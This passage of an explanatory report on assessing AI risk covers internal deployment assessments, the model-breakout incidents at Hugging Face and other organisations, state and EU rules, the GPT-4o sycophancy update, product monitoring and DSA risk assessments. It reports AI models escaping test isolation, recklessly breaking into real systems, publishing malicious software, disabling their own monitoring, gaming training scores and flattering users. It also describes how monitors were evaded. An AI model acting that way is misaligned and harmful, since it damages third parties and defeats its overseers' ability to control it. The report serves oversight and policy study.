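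Evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR thought the most advanced models would find it very difficult to get past such monitors, because they needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. This reassurance will weaken if later models can do the same tasks without written reasoning.

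METR acknowledges the limits of this pilot. A company could withdraw without an announcement, so readers can't tell whether other companies took part and left. The participants could remove or anonymise their confidential information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. The assessment covered only misbehaving AI, and the risk from malicious insiders may need a separate assessment.

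METR assesses a company periodically instead of at each new model's release, which suits systems that may never be released. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026 and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models were attempting cybersecurity tests. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model was the main driver of the intrusion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, doing so only after Hugging Face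 had made the attack public.

The models had used a software flaw that nobody knew about, so no assessor could have listed it as a risk. An assessor could still have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, how quickly anyone would notice and who could stop the test. The warning signs might also have led to a new assessment. Under Delaney and colleagues' proposal, a developer that regarded them as a serious incident would have had to update its safety case within 14 days, a deadline that probably fell before the breach. Forlini (2026) notes in Fortune that two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident on the same day as OpenAI.

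OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. In the tests, built by an outside company, the models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

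In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Meta disclosed a similar breakout soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that a Google model had also entered real companies' systems.

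A prior assessment should have caught the open internet connection. The fault was in the test environment, so someone could have found it by checking each environment once before use. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards was much less likely to reveal it, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six that showed the fault.

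Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort covered internal coding agents but missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Tests against fictional targets can look harmless, and an internal experiment may not appear on anyone's list of systems in use. Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to keep models contained. It now asks evaluators to verify before every test that the environment is isolated, confirm that the task can be solved, state clearly what the model may do, and monitor the model in real time.

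Evidence about motive was harder to obtain in advance. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the models had been reckless. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

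Anthropic later built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real life because the models' output had correctly described the environment as simulated. It also found that its new live monitors would reliably catch the behaviour, but that a different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to staff and transcripts, initially for eight weeks.

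OpenAI's other published cases also concern opportunity. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. An assessor therefore needs to know whether agents have permission to change a monitor, as well as how well it works.

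### Assessing a training run

Some of these behaviours may begin in training, where models practise tasks and software scores the results. If a model can get a high score by cheating, training may make it cheat more. Axios reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviours that contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February 2026 after signs that the model was gaming its scores. By spring, the company was creating practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month. During the pause, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments, the settings in which models practise, for faults such as rewards for cheating and tasks that didn't work. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings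 as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. In the cybersecurity simulations, it misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public models. Anthropic had selected the environments for their faults, so the experiment can't show how much an ordinary training run contributes to such behaviour. It does suggest that an assessment should begin with the training environments, before the run starts.

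### Legal duties on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing. Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

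New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. The table is based mainly on a comparison by METR (2026).

| Rules | Start | Duties on internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
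| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework that covers internal use; regular confidential summaries of risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, with a more detailed framework; developers have to register | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | None required |
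| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | A yearly independent audit of procedures |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Assessment of risks throughout a model's life; protection against insiders, including models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | External evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to or safer than earlier ones |

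The Illinois audit will check whether a developer followed its own framework, but does not have to establish that the developer's models are safe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the auditor must also report on internal controls and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers will need an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns, with monthly updates to those who use it. California has similar protections, while New York's law has none. These protections matter more for internal systems than for products because employees may be the only people who know about a problem with an internal system.

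The EU Code binds only the companies that sign it, and others have to show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code covers internal use less explicitly than California's law does, but its definition of use includes use by the developer. It also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that developers must assess, and requires them to describe how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models.

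### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the rules as they stood in January 2026, before the Illinois law. The first is uncertainty about which internal uses the rules cover. California and New York require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Companies must publish a report on an individual model only when they release it to third parties. OpenAI would therefore not have to publish a report on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion while it kept that model internal. A federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would have a similar weakness, because its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only to models that leave the developer. The AI Act appears to cover systems that developers put into service for their own use, except those built solely for scientific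 research.

The second gap arises because internal systems change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. Each change may be too small to report under the company's own criteria, even if the system is much more capable by March. The next quarterly summary may mention this, but until then the state could be relying on an assessment that no longer describes the system.

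The third gap is in what regulators know. Californian officials receive summaries that they cannot independently check against test results. European regulators get a high-level description of a developer's procedures, but detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market. Some rules allow officials to demand more, which helps only if they know what to ask for. New York's register will list developers but not the models they use internally. The Illinois audits should help somewhat because developers will have to give auditors the material they reasonably need.

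A stricter rule would have drawbacks. The same use of an agent can be both ordinary work and part of an experiment to improve it, and a law that treated every trial as a deployment would burden harmless research.

### Whether developers comply

The first major test of California's law revealed another gap. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. SB 53's definitions help explain why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can therefore break into another company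 without the law requiring a report. The EU Code, by contrast, requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked California to go beyond reporting requirements and strengthen cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve all relevant documents.

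Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies meet their duties on internal use. SB 53 exempts the regular summaries from public records requests, so the public can't see whether a company has submitted one or how thorough it is. The known complaints concern published documents. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

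*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a broader complaint that the Midas Project made in September. The framework that OpenAI published in May under SB 53 commits it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Its system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

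OpenAI did publish assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that policy doesn't assess loss of control. If so, the reply doesn't explain the missing tier in the category closest to what happened in July. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the complaint is a watchdog's allegation, not an official finding. Even OpenAI's compliance with the older policy is in question. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the Hugging Face incident appeared to meet the policy's "critical" level of danger, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development.

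*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a first step. It recommends that California improve its ability to assess models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

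## Assessing widely used products

Unlike the developer of an internal system, the developer of a public product can learn from the complaints and recorded requests of millions of people outside the company. Those people can also be hurt if the developer's assessment is wrong. Developers therefore usually test a new version before any user sees it, then release it to more and more people while watching for problems.

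### Tests before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT in spring 2025. Automated tests came first and covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. In-house experts then talked at length with the model, in what staff called "vibe checks", to catch problems the automated tests had missed. They relied partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and partly on their own taste.

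OpenAI ran separate safety tests that could block a release. These mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, but also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI measured invented facts and deception mainly to track its progress. For its most advanced models and for risky new features, it also asked people inside and outside the company to attack the system, which is called red teaming.

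Automated tests and red teaming work best together. A pharmacist testing the medicines chatbot might pretend to be a patient who insists that her doctor told her to take methotrexate every day. If the chatbot confirms the daily dose, the pharmacy chain can correct the fault and add the conversation to its automated tests, which will catch the fault if it returns in a later version. Over time, these tests become a record of past failures, but they are less useful for finding failures that nobody has thought of yet.

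For major launches, OpenAI publishes a system card, which describes how it tested a model and what it found. Developers have adopted such documents unevenly. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Outsiders can at least compare a card with what its developer promised to report, as the Midas Project did with the card for GPT-6 Astra. But a product can change a lot between cards. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT.

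### Comparing versions on live users

In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, then compares how the two groups respond. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups probably comes from the versions rather than from differences between the users.

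Suppose 10,000 patients ask each version of the medicines chatbot one question and rate the answer. If 60 per cent like the old version's answer and 62 per cent like the new one's, the chain can be fairly confident that patients prefer the new version. Two equally popular versions would differ by that much in fewer than one test in 200.

The same test would reveal very little about dangerous answers. Suppose the old version gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100,000, and the new one does so five times as often. There is about a 55 per cent chance that neither group would get any dangerous answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the old rate, the chain would need about 2.4 million questions in each group. With the rate doubled, patients using the new version would get about 24 more dangerous answers than they would have from the old one. An A/B test is therefore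 best for outcomes that are common and appear quickly, and the developer should run it only after the safety tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health, make them too emotionally reliant on the model or encourage risky behaviour.

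The problem began in training, when software scored the model's answers on several signals and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of fresh data and of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

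An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. If another change then raises the flattering answer's approval score to 1, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.71. Neither change would have had this effect alone.

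OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

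The numbers were favourable, but a few testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor early use and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem is clear |
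| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy, improving its other tests and planning to let volunteers try some models before release. It had said little about this update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

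OpenAI published these plans a week after the faulty release, so the account can't show whether they worked. It also gives no figures for the size of the A/B test, the ratings or the number of people harmed.

### Why the checks failed

The automated tests could not detect sycophancy because none of them covered it. A test for sycophancy is easy to add, but the next problem may be another behaviour that the tests don't cover.

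The deeper problem with the A/B test was that it measured whether users were pleased, which training had already rewarded. If the model had learned to flatter people, the flattery would make it worse but improve its test results. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls their plan to quit their job brilliant, then regret quitting three months later. To avoid this, a developer needs at least one measure that was not used in training, such as an independent expert's rating of whether the advice was sound.

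The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. A tester's unease is a good reason for a short delay and a targeted test, but not always for cancelling a release. OpenAI describes one case in which the unease was justified, but outsiders don't know how often its testers have felt the same way about a model that turned out to be fine. If a tester feels that a model is "off", colleagues could spend a day presenting it with bad plans and false beliefs, and count how often it agrees.

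### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the developer might give a new version to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone, with a check before each increase. Its main purpose, unlike that of an A/B test, is to limit the damage from a fault that earlier tests missed. Suppose an update makes the medicines chatbot give dangerous answers to one question in 100,000, and the chain needs three days to notice and reverse it. At 10 million questions a day, about 300 people would get a dangerous answer if everyone had the update, but only about three if 1 per cent of users did. However, with only about one dangerous answer a day, the chain might take much longer to notice.

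A stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI completed its rollout on Friday, but the fault became clear only on Sunday. If the company had paused the rollout at a tenth of its users for four days, it might have spared most of the others, provided the smaller group's feedback made the problem equally clear.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version, which the developer must have kept in working order. OpenAI's quick change to the system prompt was useful because the full rollback took another day. An old version can also be dangerous. If regulators issued a warning about a medicine last week, last month's version of the chatbot might give advice that is no longer safe. The chain should therefore test both the version it is about to release and the one it would return to.

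Rollback also can't undo what people have already done. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025), Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at Google, recommend judging severity by three criteria from the United Nations' guidance on business and human rights: how many people a harm affects, how grave it is, and whether anyone can put it right. A simple score of likelihood times impact leaves out the third criterion. The same faulty update may produce a rude answer and an answer that persuades someone to stop taking their medicine, but restoring the old model will help only with the first.

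### Monitoring real conversations

Tests before release can't reproduce everything that happens when millions of people use a product. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, examines how organisations monitor AI systems after release. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The report divides monitoring into six categories, and the table applies each to the medicines chatbot.

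| Category | Question in the NIST report | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are answers about newly approved medicines less accurate? |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do answers arrive late or incomplete in the evening? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Do patients understand when they need to ask a pharmacist? |
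| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Are people finding ways around the block on doses? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Does the chain delete health data when it should? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do fewer patients see a doctor when they need one? |

Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. The researchers suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored. Sycophancy would belong in this category, and participants named it among the patterns they did not know how to monitor.

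The number of conversations makes human monitoring difficult. Twenty pharmacists, each reading one conversation a minute for eight hours, would cover only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's 10 million daily questions, so the chain would need software to choose most of what they read. If they read only conversations that the software had flagged, they would never learn what it had missed, so they should also read a random sample of the others. Often they couldn't tell whether an answer was right without the patient's medical history. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers to compare with live outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable.

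Monitoring can also invade people's privacy. Some tools, such as Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use its models, give analysts only combined information about many conversations. Other tools let staff see more but keep the data inside the company under separate safeguards. The first approach protects users better but loses detail. For example, if the pharmacy chain shows analysts only topics that at least 1,000 patients have raised, nobody will see a dangerous pattern among 30 patients who take a rare medicine. For a short list of high-risk medicines, the chain could have trained pharmacists read the conversations after software has removed the names. Software also can't reliably determine people's intentions. A question about how much of a medicine is fatal might come from a nursing student, a worried parent or someone planning suicide.

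Rao and colleagues found no settled standards for monitoring AI systems. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it and what to do when they found something strange. The report lists these problems but doesn't measure how common they are or which methods work best.

### Incident reports

Users and staff can report failures that automated monitoring doesn't recognise. The number of reports is a poor estimate of the number of failures, though, because a patient who gets a wrong dose may not know it is wrong. If the chain receives 12 reports in a week, it can't tell whether there were 12 failures or 12,000. Reports are more useful for discovering new kinds of failure, which the chain can then look for in its records and count.

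Sharing reports between companies would help developers learn from one another's failures, but the systems for doing so are poor. Rao and colleagues note that incident databases use different criteria, that no central body receives reports, and that some people don't know whether bad model behaviour should be reported to the same place as a security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to publicise their own failures. Participants thought that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage, which would be more likely to pick up a chatbot that says something outrageous than one that gives 5,000 people slightly wrong advice.

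### Users as test subjects

A/B tests and staged rollouts are experiments on people, most of whom have not agreed to take part. Because OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance, a user who asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to leave their partner had no particular reason to suspect its advice had changed.

One argument for testing an update on a small group of users is that releasing it to everyone is also an experiment, with more subjects and no comparison group. A small test exposes fewer people and makes it easier to find out what the update does. This is a good reason to run tests, but it doesn't justify running them without telling the people involved.

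OpenAI's plan for an opt-in "alpha" phase addresses the objection better, since people who join know they are trying something unfinished. An alpha phase can't replace tests on ordinary users, because volunteers are probably more confident with technology and less likely to be in a crisis. The pharmacy chain could invite volunteers first, then tell all patients that it compares versions and let them opt out. It could also exclude questions about methotrexate and decide in advance what result would end the comparison early.

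Stricter approval can also delay research. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that even studies exempt from human-subjects rules could wait months for permission. If approval takes months for a careful study but days for a product update, companies may learn about their users mainly from updates.

### When to assess a product again

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". No company could fully assess every change, but the case shows that the size of a technical change doesn't reliably predict its effect on users. The pharmacy chain should review the risks whenever it changes the model, its standing instructions, its memory or the training signals, and it should test the combined version even if each part has already passed.

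A product may also need a new assessment when only its use has changed. By 2025, many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it saw less of a year earlier. A list of software changes would not have revealed this. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted developers to set baselines and thresholds that would prompt a review or a correction. For example, the pharmacy chain might reassess its chatbot if the share of questions from people under 18 doubled, or if patients began asking it to interpret blood tests.

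### Systemic risk assessments in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess their effects on society as well as on individual users. The rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks that a company must assess and reduce. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

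Companies must assess these risks at least once a year and, according to What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation*, when they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on them. Lawfare explains that they must also report on the risks and what they are doing about them, obtain an independent audit of their compliance and respond to its findings. The first 19 services published their reports in November 2024.

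The duty to assess critical features in advance depends on a company recognising that a feature is critical. OpenAI expected the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic to be subtle. If the DSA's duties had applied to ChatGPT at the time, the company might sincerely have concluded that the update needed no special assessment.

### The investigation of Grok

The main test of this duty for generative AI concerns X, a social media platform with about 115 million monthly users in the EU, and its chatbot Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to make images of children undressed or in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

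The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. It is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before introducing features that had a critical impact. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that such failures would breach Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the DSA. The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

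The case is still open. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no preliminary findings or decision on Grok. The €120 million fine X received in December 2025 predates this investigation.

Vergnolle, who has studied X's reports, says that none of the three annual assessments mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In the last quarter of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Her article is an opinion piece based on her forthcoming study, and the Commission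 may reach a different conclusion.

If Vergnolle is right, the main failure occurred before anyone estimated how likely or severe any risk was. A company that leaves a feature out of its assessment won't find that feature's risks, however good its method is.

### ChatGPT's designation

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

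Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and it isn't clear how far the DSA's duties extend to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA covers risks from a service and its "related systems", and that the ordinary chat function is arguably a related system. If it isn't, OpenAI would have to assess how ChatGPT chooses and ranks news sources, but perhaps not how it responds when someone confides in it for an hour without a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment could still examine the model's design quite broadly, because the design affects the information that users receive. They add that OpenAI will have to account for its new advertising system.

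### What studies of the published assessments found

Researchers have criticised the assessments so far. The Knight-Georgetown Institute examined the first round and found that companies paid too little attention to how the design of their services contributed to risk, and were vague about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. Liberties and EPD, two organisations that promote civil liberties and democracy, compared the first round with the one published in November 2025. They found no meaningful progress on threats to elections and public debate, and found that companies still mostly blamed outsiders who misused their services.

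A company that attributes a risk to outsiders tends to respond by removing their accounts and posts. If its recommendation system spreads the material, it may need to change that system. In November 2026, the European Commission attributed one such problem, a "rabbit hole effect", to TikTok's recommendations in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

What to Fix, which studies how people make money on social media, scored the assessments out of 20 for their treatment of this subject. LinkedIn scored lowest with 1 and X highest with 7. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* notes that earlier reviews also found a lack of robust data on whether companies' countermeasures worked. Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter oversight, and they judged what the reports contained, not whether the services became safer. However, their criticisms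 are broadly consistent, and some of the Commission's findings are similar.

*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that Meta failed to properly assess the likelihood and severity of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of these used AI-generated images of public figures. Meta's first four annual reports identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

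Regulators have not made it very clear what a good assessment looks like. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, for mostly describing what companies and others had written. The overview also didn't make clear which sources supported which claims. The companies' reports still have some value because technology companies rarely discuss the social risks of their products in public, as Bernard observes in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (2025). Vergnolle could see that Grok was missing from X's assessments only because X had to publish them.

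### Who can check the evidence

Companies hold most of the data an outsider would need to check an assessment, and they choose what to publish. They have good reasons to withhold some of it. Rao and colleagues note that usage records may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that the company may have promised confidentiality to business customers.

The DSA partly solves this problem by letting vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks and whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. OpenAI will come under the same rules. Unvetted researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, but this will probably be much less useful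 for ChatGPT than for a social network because most chatbot conversations are private.

### Slow effects on society

Some effects of a product may take years to appear and have many causes. If reported loneliness among a country's teenagers rises after a chatbot becomes popular, the chatbot might be responsible, but so might social media, school closures or a change in how researchers measure loneliness. Lonely teenagers may also be more likely to use chatbots in the first place. Rao and colleagues listed long-term tracking among the difficulties of monitoring and found no agreed measures of whether a system benefits people.

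A developer can plan a rollout to provide better evidence of a product's effects. Suppose the pharmacy chain introduces its chatbot in ten randomly chosen regions and waits a year before introducing it in ten others. If hospital admissions for medicine errors rise only in the first ten, the chatbot is a plausible cause. The comparison would be weaker if patients in the other regions used rival chatbots. If a product is already available everywhere, there are no regions without it to compare. Researchers could still invite some users to stop for a month, but this would reveal little about effects that take years to appear.

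Allison-Hope and colleagues also point out that one company often sees only a small part of a problem, such as when people who exploit children move between social media and private messaging services. They argue that focusing on about 20 of the largest services may give only a partial view of systemic risk in the EU. They recommend that companies share information about threats and that analysts study companies' assessments together.

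A company can act while it is still uncertain whether its product causes harm. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, without first establishing that it had harmed anyone's mental health. That decision was easy because a better version was available and going back had few drawbacks. A company will find it harder to remove a feature that people enjoy and that earns money when the evidence of harm is a weak correlation over five years. It can make the decision easier by deciding before release what evidence would lead it to change or withdraw the feature.

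## What triggers a full assessment: stage, reach, use and capability

The Digital Services Act's extra duties apply only to services with a very large number of users in the EU. The number of users is the trigger, the fact that makes a full assessment compulsory. Other rules depend on how far a system has developed, what people use it for or what it can do. An organisation has to be able to check a trigger before it does the assessment, so any trigger is only a rough guide to risk and will include some low-risk systems and miss some high-risk ones.

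*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-21, contains two widely applied triggers. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it, and nearly all US federal agencies have to follow it when they use AI. The EU's AI Act has triggers of all four kinds.

| Trigger | Rule | Key wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
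| Stage | M-25-21 | A pilot "of limited scale and duration" | Exempt from the minimum safeguards, on conditions |
| Stage | AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research and testing "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" | Outside the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions |
| Use | M-25-21 | Output that is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on rights or safety | Minimum safeguards apply |
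| Use | AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | A listed use, unless it poses no "significant risk of harm" | Duties for high-risk systems apply |
| Reach | AI Act, Annex XIII | "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union" | Counts towards a decision to impose stricter duties |
| Capability | AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 floating-point operations in training | The Act presumes that the stricter duties apply |

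### Pilots in US agencies

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. An agency has to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, collect feedback and, where appropriate, offer appeals. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. An agency that can't comply has to stop using the system.

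A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people who may interact with the system can opt in or out "when possible", and the agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable". *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) lists the exemption as new since the previous administration's memorandum.

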